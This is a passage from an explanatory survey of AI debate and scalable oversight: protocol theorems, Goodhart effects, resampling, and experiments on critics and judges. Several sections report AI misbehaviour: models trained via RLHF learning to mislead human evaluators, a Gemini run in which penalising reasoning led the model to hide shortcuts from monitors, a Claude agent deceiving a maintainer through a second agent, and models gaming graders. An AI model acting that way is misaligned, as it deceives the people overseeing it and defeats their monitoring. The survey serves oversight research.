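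The protection against false claims is weaker than in the doubly-efficient protocol. It holds on average over many questions, so a dishonest prover may still win on some of them. It also relies on a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then chooses the best response. For every dishonest prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average score low without using vastly more computation, but a different prover may require a different estimator. The proof constructs the estimator using the correct answers, which nobody has in practice. It shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training would find one. Researchers have since begun to test whether training does.

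The protocol also requires a lot of computation. With q subclaims in each round, the bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, which is about 134 million when q is 9. The score guaranteed to an honest prover is also small. If ρ is 4 and the argument has five levels, it is 1/4,096 of the largest stake, so training might require thousands of debates before the reward for honesty is detectable.

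The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of a faulty definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and joined the paper as authors.

### How little the judge has to read

Human time may be the scarcest resource in a debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure it by the number of bits the judge has to read. The proposer writes down the result of every elementary step in a calculation, and the critic gives the address of a wrong step. The judge reads the address, the step's result and its two inputs. For a calculation with a trillion steps, the address takes 40 bits and the other three values take one bit each.

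The same method works on the judge's own reasoning. After an ordinary debate, the proposer writes out how the judge would reach a verdict, and the critic points to one error in that calculation. Debate can then settle any problem in PSPACE while the judge reads a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds only a fixed number of bits. This is close to the best possible, because under any protocol the judge has to read about 20 bits if the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question.

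This saving again requires debaters with unlimited computing power, because the transcript may be enormous and a critic can't give the location of a flaw it can't find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the saving would hold for debaters with limited computing power, and whether it would appear at all in debates between real language models.

### Sampling instead of searching

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), written by Brown-Cohen and the three researchers who repaired the stability theorem, presents a simpler protocol. The proposer again splits a claim into parts, but also states whether each part is true. The critic then checks how sensitive the argument is. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the proposer loses immediately. Otherwise the critic draws one part at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the proposer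 must defend that part in the same way. After a fixed number of levels, the judge checks the last claim directly.

The critic only has to know how the conclusion depends on the parts, not whether any part is true. The table applies this to a claim based on 99 papers. The last column gives the average number of runs needed to catch a false conclusion in the worst case, assuming the argument has five levels with the same structure.

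| How the conclusion depends on the papers | ρ | Smallest chance of drawing a wrong paper if the conclusion is false | Average runs needed over five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 must be right | 99 | 1% | 9.5 billion |
| A majority is enough, and 50 seem to support it | 50 | 2% | 313 million |
| A majority is enough, and 66 seem to support it | 3.9 | 26% | 880 |
| A majority is enough, and all 99 seem to support it | 2.0 | 51% | 30 |

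If the original answer is true and the proposer has an argument within the limit, an honest proposer wins every run. If the answer is false, the proposer loses each run with probability at least 1/ρᵈ whatever strategy it uses, where d is the number of levels. This is a *worst-case* guarantee because it holds for every question, not just on average. Following the rules honestly is also a *dominant strategy*, so a player can choose it without knowing what the opponent will do. Li and colleagues expect this to make training easier than training toward the Stackelberg equilibrium of the earlier protocol.

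Strong evidence requires many runs. In the table's third row, a false answer may survive a single run 99.9 per cent of the time, so the likelihood ratio for one survival could be as low as 1.001. After about 4,100 runs, a false answer has at most a 1 per cent chance of having survived them all, and the ratio is at least 100. Extra runs help here more than extra language-model critics often do, because the path through the argument depends on chance rather than on what the critic overlooks. The judge can still make the same mistakes about the final claims in every run.

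Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol of this kind can do much better. If a protocol can use human judgement only by asking people questions and reading their answers, a reliable check takes on the order of ρᵈ questions or equivalent checks, where ρ is the best stability available. This holds even if the critic is honest and can see the whole argument, because the errors behind a false conclusion may be spread so thinly that a smaller sample would probably miss them. The limit applies to each argument, not just the hardest ones, so the protocol is *instance-optimal*. A better method would need another source of information, perhaps the critic's own ability to solve parts of the problem.

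### A belief that no argument would shift

In Evan Hubinger's 2020 proposal, *AI safety via market making*, one model predicts what a person will think about a question at the end of the procedure. A second model looks for an argument that will move the person as far as possible from that prediction. The proposal doesn't need two opponents of equal strength.

Suppose the first model predicts that an engineer will be 60 per cent confident that a bridge is safe. The second model shows her a misleading report, and her confidence rises to 90 per cent. The first model learns to predict 90. The second model can now move her away from that prediction by showing her what is wrong with the report, which lowers her confidence to 20 per cent. Training settles when the second model cannot find an argument that moves her away from the first model's prediction.

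The contest is appealing because the model that misled the engineer also has an incentive to expose its own trick. But the procedure settles on the truth only if she finds the correction more convincing than the misleading report. If the correction requires mathematics she can't follow, training may settle at 90 per cent. The resulting belief resembles Wright's superassertible statement, except that it only has to withstand the arguments one model can find, as judged by one person.

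*From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies market making to groups of language models and contrasts it with "a contest of persuasion or subjective judgment". This contrast overstates the difference, because where the belief settles still depends on the listener's judgement.

### Rival advocates in economics

Economists studied similar contests long before AI debate. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts considered advocates who may hide facts but can't lie about them. Suppose a seller has a certificate that grades a used car from 1 to 10. If the buyer assumes that a hidden grade is a 1, every seller with a higher grade will show the certificate. This works only if the buyer knows the certificate exists and draws the right conclusion when the seller hides it.

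Milgrom and Roberts showed that competition can protect a less sophisticated buyer. Suppose that whenever the buyer is about to make the wrong choice, some advocate prefers the right one and can prove the relevant facts. That advocate will speak up, so the buyer can reach the right decision without working out what any advocate's silence means.

In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Hyun Song Shin (1998) compared an arbitrator who relies on two rival parties with one who investigates alone. He found that the rivals can be more useful even if the investigator is, on average, as well informed as they are. To see why in a simplified case, suppose either party is equally likely to be right, and a lone investigator finds proof 70 per cent of the time and otherwise guesses. The investigator will be wrong in 15 per cent of cases.

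Now suppose that the claimant has proof of the truth 90 per cent of the time and the defendant 50 per cent of the time, and that each reveals only favourable proof. If neither produces any, the arbitrator should rule against the claimant, because the claimant would probably have had proof if the claim were valid. The arbitrator is then wrong only when the claimant is right but has no proof, which happens in 5 per cent of cases. The improvement comes from putting the burden of proof on the better-informed party. If both parties had proof 70 per cent of the time, the arbitrator would again be wrong in 15 per cent of cases.

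These results apply only in part to AI debate, because language models can lie. The debate protocols try to address this by letting the critic keep challenging a false statement until the judge can check it, but an obfuscated argument prevents that check. Shin's reasoning also applies to a critic's silence. As with Mayo's severe tests, the silence is good evidence only if the critic would probably have found an error had there been one.

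### From perfect play to trained models

In the theorems about limited debaters, the *correct* answer to a large question means the one that follows from human judgements on small questions. If people consistently misjudge a certain kind of step, a protocol can therefore reliably deliver the conclusion that their mistakes imply. The doubly-efficient protocol allows for random disagreement between people, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when human judgements are systematically wrong on some questions.

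Irving and colleagues had similar doubts about judges. People tend to be more likely to accept an argument if they already believe its conclusion, so it may be hard to convince a judge that a claim they find plausible is false. A judge may also have to rule on one inference from a thousand-page proof without knowing what most of its terms mean. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, selecting better ones or training them, and expect experiments to show whether this is enough. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can still choose which true things to say.

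The theorems also show only that an honest debater can win, not that a trained model will learn to be honest. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) proposes judging a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. This standard is useful because training pushes a model towards whatever wins most often. The most persuasive answer is the true one if the judge and critic are perfect, but with real ones it may be an answer whose flaw the critic can't find or the judge can't recognise.

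No theorem guarantees that training will settle on honest play, either. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both models learn to be honest, then forget how to catch lies because they no longer encounter any, so one starts lying again and wins for a while. They suggest measuring whether the judge's opinion is still swinging back and forth at the end of a debate, which would be a warning sign. Programs have reached superhuman strength at Go by playing against themselves, but the rules of Go determine the winner, so a player can't win by persuading a judge.

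## The view that training against a critic selects for persuasiveness

A model trained on a judge's verdicts can earn reward by persuading the judge, even when its output is false. Suppose a correct proof with a clumsy explanation survives criticism 70 per cent of the time, while an incorrect but polished one survives 80 per cent of the time. The incorrect proof earns more reward on average, so training makes the model write more proofs like it. Because the reward depends only on the verdict, training favours correct proofs only when the judge is more likely to accept them.

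On this view, training can select for persuasiveness even if the model isn't dishonest and the judge is right about nearly everything. The model only has to sometimes produce outputs that the judge wrongly approves, and training has to continue long enough to make them common. "Persuasive" outputs here include any that the judge approves for reasons other than their correctness, such as a confident tone or an argument too long to check.

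Some of the people who developed these training methods share the worry. Paul Christiano, who helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and co-wrote the original debate proposal, gave the public Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He began by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field 2026), he and the host, Geoffrey Hinton, called RLHF a temporary band-aid because it gives models an incentive to score highly rather than to help people, and said that models are learning to game the grading. Hinton said that producing answers people like "is not the same as ensuring that it is pursuing goals we intended". In another lecture, Christiano added that models can tell when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they believe the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs 2026,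 *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. As Field recounts it, a Claude agent posted malicious code to a software project. When the human maintainer resisted, the agent created a second agent, which posed as a user of the product and helped persuade the maintainer that the request was reasonable. The case shows that a model can seek a reviewer's approval through deception, but it does not show that the model learned to do so from training against reviewers.

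Researchers who favour debate accept part of the argument. Kenton and colleagues, whose results are encouraging for debate, write that "hacking the judge is probably the default result from training with debate" unless developers restrict the players.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once governments relied on them for control. *Goodhart's law* now refers to a broader claim, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quotes in its usual form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, the jeweller's acid test could become less reliable once a dealer paid for every piece that passed it.

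The law covers several effects, some much worse than others. In the mildest, a score equals true quality plus random noise. If quality and noise vary equally and both follow a bell curve, an output that scores four points above average is, on average, only two points better than average, and noise accounts for the other two. The top scorer will usually be worse than its score suggests. But a higher score always means higher expected quality, so picking the top scorer still works better on average than picking at random.

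Quality can fall when the link between score and quality breaks down among unusual outputs. Longer student essays may be better because careful students write more, but a program that maximises length will soon produce repetition. The sceptics' argument depends on this more serious effect. If training against a critic produced only the milder one, the surviving outputs would be less reliable than their scores suggested, but more training would still help.

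### Trying again until something survives

Selection can make the surviving answers less reliable even if the model learns nothing. Suppose a model gives a true answer 80 per cent of the time on 50 of 100 questions and never on the other 50. As in the earlier example, 90 per cent of true answers and 20 per cent of false ones survive. If the model attempts each question once, it gives 40 true answers and 60 false ones. Of these, 36 true and 12 false answers survive, so 75 per cent of the survivors are true, as before.

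Now suppose the developer has the model retry each question until an answer survives. On an easier question, each attempt has a 72 per cent chance of producing a true survivor and a 4 per cent chance of producing a false one, so the first survivor is true about 95 per cent of the time (72 out of 76). On a hard question, the first survivor is always false. Every question eventually gets a surviving answer, but only about 47 of the 100 answers are true.

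The critic and judge are as good as before, but the surviving answers are less reliable because the model now gets as many attempts at the hard questions as it takes to produce a mistake that the judge misses.

| Attempt on which the answer survived | True survivors | False survivors | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.0 | 12.0 | 75% |
| 2 | 8.6 | 8.5 | 50% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 24% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 5.1 | 9% |
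| 5 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 3% |

Users should put little trust in an answer that survived critique on the fifth attempt, but they can't know to discount it if they are told only that it survived. Developers could help by reporting the number of attempts, or by giving no answer after two or three failures.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, that the critic has the same error rates on every question and that the developer keeps trying until an answer survives. Its most important assumption is that the model cannot answer some questions correctly. If the model had a 40 per cent chance of being right on every question, 75 per cent of the surviving answers would be true, however many attempts it took.

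In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this pattern in computer code. They used two sets of short programming problems, each with a few tests to check a solution. Other researchers had written many more tests for the same problems, so Stroebl and colleagues could count the programs that passed the original tests but were wrong. Weaker models produced a larger share of these. Even with unlimited attempts, many of the weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model. Likewise, in the example of 100 questions, a model that answered 50 correctly in one attempt would beat the one that reached 47 by resampling.

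They also gave each correct program a value and each undetected bug a penalty. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even when attempts were free. When the penalty for a bug was larger than the value of a correct program, the best policy for some weak models was to make no attempts.

These results are now partly of historical interest, because the models are old and the effect came largely from problems with poor tests. Newer models fail less often on such problems, so they produce fewer incorrect programs that the tests could wrongly accept. But the limit comes from the checker. If a checker accepts some false outputs, more attempts can't reduce its chance of accepting each one. Stroebl and colleagues contrast this with a computer proof checker, which does not accept false proofs. A developer with a proof checker can resample as long as the budget allows and lose only time.

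### Rewarding whatever survives

Stroebl and colleagues point out that developers often train models on outputs selected this way, so a checker's mistakes can end up in the training data. A second calculation shows how these mistakes could change a model over many rounds.

At the start, 40 per cent of the model's outputs are true and 59 per cent are false in ordinary ways. The other 1 per cent are false in a way that neither the critic nor the judge ever catches. True outputs survive 90 per cent of the time, ordinary falsehoods 20 per cent and undetected falsehoods always. In each round, training multiplies the share of each kind of output by its survival rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100 per cent. After n rounds, the three kinds are in the proportions

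0.4 × 0.9ⁿ : 0.59 × 0.2ⁿ : 0.01.

| Rounds of training | True | Ordinary falsehoods | Undetected falsehoods | Survival rate of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 59% | 1% | 49% |
| 4 | 96% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 90% |
| 20 | 83% | 0% | 17% | 92% |
| 35 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 95% |
| 50 | 17% | 0% | 83% | 98% |

Training helps a lot at first because it removes the ordinary falsehoods. By round 4, however, most of the remaining false outputs are undetectable. About 93 per cent of false outputs now survive critique, compared with 90 per cent of true ones, so survival is no longer evidence that an output is true. Although 96 per cent of outputs are true, a user would be wrong to credit the critic for this, since it can no longer identify the 4 per cent to reject. Further rounds make the model worse, but a developer who watched only the survival rate would see it improve throughout.

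Much of the harm comes from wrongly rejecting true outputs. If every true output survived, training would favour true outputs and undetected falsehoods equally, so their ratio would stay at 40 to 1 and the share of true outputs would settle at about 98 per cent. Adding more critics caused similar harm in the earlier example, but training also replaces the rejected outputs with more like those that survived.

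Several of the assumptions favour the sceptics. The critic and judge never improve, true outputs never become easier to defend, and true answers lose share to falsehoods that may answer different questions. In practice, a model can learn to explain correct answers more clearly, which would raise their survival rate. The assumption that the model can't invent new kinds of deceptive output favours the defenders. The rounds don't correspond to a particular number of training steps, so the table doesn't show when a real model would begin to decline.

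### Over-optimising a reward model

Gao and colleagues measured a similar rise and fall in 2022. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they treated one large reward model as the standard of true quality. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series to score well with the smaller ones. As optimisation went on, the score from the large model rose and then fell, which they call *over-optimisation*.

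The decline followed a regular curve. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far optimisation has moved a model's outputs from where they began. For best-of-n selection, the true score relative to the start was close to

d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. Setting the slope α − 2βd to zero puts the peak at d = α/2β. The gain disappears completely at d = α/β, which is twice as far.

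Best-of-n moves along this curve slowly because the divergence grows with the logarithm of n. If the true score peaked at n = 64, the formula predicts that it would fall back to its starting value at about n = 890,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after looking at results for n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the true score also rose and then fell, but it followed a formula with β log d in place of βd.

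They also found that larger reward models led to higher true scores. A larger language model did not over-optimise more than a smaller one, although it gained less from optimisation. This was mildly reassuring for developers who expected more capable models to exploit a judge faster. But the comparison covered only two model sizes, and neither model could construct the kind of argument that current models can.

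Researchers later found the same pattern in *direct alignment* methods, which adjust a language model to human preferences without a separate reward model for it to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original work varied the amount of preference data but did not find an explicit law for its effect. A developer who sees a decline beginning could use such a law to estimate how much more data would postpone it.

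All these studies use one model's preferences as a proxy for quality. They show that optimising against one judge can eventually lower another judge's opinion of the output, which is strong evidence for the general mechanism but weaker evidence about truth.

### Wrong answers that people approved more often

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using questions with known answers. They avoided rewards or prompts that would encourage deception, to see whether ordinary training would produce it.

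In a reading task, a model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In a programming task, the model wrote a program, and the evaluators had ten minutes to judge it and could write their own tests and run the code. Wen and colleagues recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python, and compared their verdicts on 250 questions per task before and after the models' training.

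They tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other on the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests, so the model earned a reward if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, out of an average of 34.

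| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training made the models more convincing but barely more accurate. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The last column includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed.

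These figures also limit how much evidence a person's approval could provide. Even if the evaluators had approved every true answer, the likelihood ratio in the first row could have been at most 1/0.41, or about 2.4, before training and 1.5 afterwards. For programs, the limit fell from 3.4 to 2.1.

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, and wrote slightly more tests for them. The trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so the evaluators relied more on tests. In one case the original model's program passed 58 per cent of the full set of tests but failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while the trained model's program passed 27 per cent of the full set and every test the evaluators wrote. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and was less likely to contradict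 itself.

In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct. Accuracy improved, and the models misled people far less when their answers were wrong. The misleading behavior therefore came from rewarding an imperfect substitute for correctness, not from reinforcement learning itself.

The study has clear limits as evidence about adversarial critique. The models were small even for their time, with about seven billion weights, and evaluators had only three minutes to check an argument about a long passage. The programming reward was easy to satisfy without solving the problem, although it agreed with individual evaluators almost as well as they agreed with one another. Most importantly, nobody argued against the model, a setup known in debate research as consultancy. A critic might have pointed out the invented quotations.

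### A penalty on written reasoning

A test can also select for hiding an error instead of avoiding it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to score well without doing the task as intended, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem.

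The figures come from a passage in Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Meanwhile, open discussion of shortcuts in its reasoning, which Google measured by the frequency of related terms, fell by 61 per cent, so someone who monitored only the reasoning might have concluded that the model was cheating much less.

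If shortcuts rose as much as the signs of them did, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would then have increased from about 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61 per cent drop in related terms therefore greatly overstates the improvement. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

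*CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI study, found that penalising bad behaviour visible in a model's reasoning could improve the model when optimisation was light. Google cites its own accident to explain why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. The same caution applies to a critic that reads the proposer's private reasoning. If the critic wins by quoting the proposer's doubts, training will reward the proposer for leaving them out, and the critic will lose a useful source of information. The DeepMind experiments avoid this problem by hiding the reasoning from the critic.

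### A critic that learns too

Gao and colleagues' reward models and Wen and colleagues' evaluators could not adapt as the language models learned what worked on them, and no opponent exposed the language models' tricks. In debate, the critic is rewarded for exposing falsehoods, so the more often the proposer uses a trick, the more the critic gains by learning to expose it. With self-play, learning to construct misleading proofs may also help the model recognise them. Kenton and colleagues think debate is more likely than other remedies to work on more capable models, because it uses the trained model itself to help the judge.

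Suppose the critic in the second calculation improves after round 20, so that the falsehoods that used to escape it survive 80 per cent of the time instead of 100. True outputs still survive 90 per cent of the time. By round 50, more than 99 per cent of outputs would be true, instead of 17 per cent. The critic still misses four in five of these falsehoods each round, but they become rarer because they now survive less often than true outputs.

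Defenders also argue that giving true answers may be the easiest way for a proposer to survive critique. A proposer that gives a false answer has to find a new way to hide the error whenever the critic learns to spot the old one. If the answer is true, the proposer can keep giving it and use whatever it learns to explain it better. If finding the truth is easier than repeatedly hiding errors, training should eventually favour true answers, even though it doesn't directly reward truth.

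This is plausible where the proposer can find the true answer. On the hard questions in the resampling example it can't, so only a false answer can win. A developer could change this by letting the proposer admit that it doesn't know, and rewarding that admission more than a rejected answer. But the reward would have to be small enough that the proposer still tried the questions it could answer.

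Sceptics reply that a better critic may also be better at deceiving the judge, which is not trained in the DeepMind experiments. When Kenton and colleagues tried training without a word limit, the critic wrote ever longer objections and soon won almost every case, because the judge was biased towards length. Suppose in the calculation that the critic learns to expose the hidden falsehoods as before, but also becomes better at attacking true outputs, so that only 70 per cent of them survive after round 20. The falsehoods survive 80 per cent of the time, so they have the advantage again. By round 50 only 8 per cent of outputs are true, fewer than with a critic that never learned.

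The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a critic learns to expose real errors faster than it learns to invent false ones. If it becomes equally good at both, its skill at exposing real errors helps only if the judge can tell them from the invented ones.

### What each side expects

Both sides expect more outputs to survive critique as training proceeds, so deciding between them requires measuring accuracy on problems with known answers.

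If training mainly selects for persuasiveness, accuracy should rise at first and then fall while the survival rate keeps rising. False outputs should also survive more often, until they survive at least as often as true ones. If the critic's own learning prevents this, the survival rate of false outputs should stay level or fall, and accuracy should rise and then level off. Both views predict an early improvement in accuracy, so the result may depend on how long training continues.

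Researchers could also replace the judge at the end of training with an equally accurate one that makes different mistakes. A model that has learned to be right should do about as well with the new judge, while one that has learned to exploit the old judge's weaknesses should lose much of its advantage. This difference would be hidden if the new judge had the same weaknesses, and the evidence on shared errors suggests that many language models would have them. Experts with plenty of time would provide a better comparison, as they did for the reading questions in Wen and colleagues' study.

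If the critic becomes stronger and the judge stays the same, defenders expect the judge to reject more false outputs but few additional true ones. Sceptics expect it to reject more of both, especially when the critic can write at length.

Success with current models wouldn't settle the question for Christiano. He expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). His view would gain support if false outputs survived critique more often each time researchers trained a more capable proposer and critic while keeping the judge fixed.

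## Do critics expose errors, and can judges recognise a sound objection?

How training affects critics and judges depends partly on how good they already are. For a false output to be rejected, the critic has to find the error and state it, and the judge has to believe the objection. Suppose a critic finds 80 per cent of errors, explains 90 per cent of those clearly enough for someone to check, and convinces the judge in 70 per cent of the cases it explains. The judge then rejects only about half of the false outputs (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.504).

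Most experiments report only the judges' verdicts, so it can be hard to tell whether the critic missed an error or the judge failed to recognise a sound objection. A judge may also reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that few studies have checked for this. They assembled long solutions to questions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, with expert notes on the errors in the flawed ones. Leading models of the time varied widely in how well they critiqued these solutions, and human experts beat the best model on some sets.

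### Finding the error

Much of the later work builds on *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, a 2022 OpenAI study in which Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to write critiques of summaries. People who read the critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws than people working without them. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own summaries were also harder to criticise. If the proposer and the critic improve together, the number of errors that get through may not fall.

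*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, which reviewed computer code. It caught more bugs than the contractors whom OpenAI paid to review code, and on naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time. But it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. DeepSeek's developers later had to guard against their proof checker reporting nonexistent errors.

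Models without special training as critics tend to make the opposite mistake of approving wrong answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested models that solved 60 to 74 per cent of a set of programming problems and visual puzzles. When the same models judged whether a given solution was correct, they were right 76 to 91 per cent of the time. Most of their errors as critics were approvals of wrong answers rather than invented objections. Missed errors may therefore be a greater danger than false alarms, unless the critic has been trained to look for bugs.

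### Stating it

Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could recognise flawed answers with how well they could critique them. Their measurements suggested that even large models had relevant knowledge that they didn't put into their critiques. For example, a model might correctly give a summary a low score but fail to name a flaw that a reader could confirm.

Recchia and colleagues explain how such a gap could affect a debate. Suppose the question is which word most likely comes next in an unfinished document. A model may favour the right word because of many small statistical patterns that it can't list. If another word is easier to defend, a debater has a reason to argue for it instead. The problem could arise wherever models recognise patterns better than they can explain them.

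Even a critic that can explain an error may not be able to do so briefly or simply enough for the judge. The word limits that kept training stable for Kenton and colleagues also prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors in depth. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues warn in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that on some questions the best arguments on both sides may be too complex for the judge, which would produce a stalemate.

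Explaining an error seems to be less of an obstacle when the error can be demonstrated briefly. In the programming and puzzle experiments, a critic could name an input on which a program fails, or a square of a puzzle grid that breaks the proposed rule. One message from the critic was enough, as further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference to the judges' scores. In the pairings where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict with and without the extra rounds 94 to 99 per cent of the time.

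### A judge who hasn't read the story

The early debate experiments used questions about long stories that the debaters had read but the judge had not. In two studies in 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave judges written arguments for a correct and an incorrect answer, and in the second study added counter-arguments. Neither version made the judges more accurate. Selected passages from the story did help, which suggests that the judges needed evidence more than argument.

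Michael and colleagues then tried longer debates between people who could quote from the story. Judges chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent in consultancy, where they heard from a single adviser whose assigned answer was wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a 2026 paper, notes that many errors in these consultancies arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence to the judge.

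Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time and model judges 76 per cent, compared with 60 and 48 per cent when they had neither the story nor a debate. Human judges' confidence also matched their accuracy better after debate than after consultancy. When Khan and colleagues selected the debaters' arguments for persuasiveness, the judges became more accurate. This gives some support to the view that truth has an advantage in debate, but these judges could compare quotations.

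Quotations can give a judge missing facts but not the ability to follow a proof. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* by adding mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. Debate still beat consultancy when the adviser had to defend a wrong answer half the time. But when the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge the question directly.

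Debate also outperforms consultancy more easily when the adviser is wrong half the time, because a judge who always follows that adviser is right on only 50 per cent of questions. If the adviser instead chooses its own answer and is right on 75 per cent of questions, the same judge scores 75 per cent. This second arrangement, called *open consultancy*, is closer to the situation of someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot.

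### A judge who has the text but may not follow it

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used open consultancy as its baseline. A strong model proposed a solution to each of 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, and the same model, acting as critic, decided whether to agree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. An update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added mathematics competition problems.

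They scored the judges by *macro-F1*, which combines how well a judge identifies correct answers with how well it identifies incorrect ones. Accuracy alone can make a judge that approves every answer look better than it is. If 61 per cent of the answers were correct, such a judge would have an accuracy of 61 per cent but a macro-F1 of 0.38. The table gives the macro-F1 for each pair of models under four arrangements.

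| Task | Strong model / judge | Answer alone | Answer and its author's defence | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
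| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight pairings as successes because full debate beat the author's defence, but the choice of baseline matters. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge did better with debate than with a defence because the defence had misled it. It did just as well with the answer alone as with debate. Compared with the answer alone, one critique raised the score by 7 to 19 points in four pairings and by no more than about 2 points in the others.

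In the original five pairings, on code and puzzles, debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. On code, the smaller Qwen critic was less than one point better than its judge, and the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse. In the three successful pairings, the judge's score after reading the critique came within three points of the critic's. These judges improved mostly by rejecting more wrong answers. The share of wrong answers they approved fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of correct answers they rejected stayed about the same.

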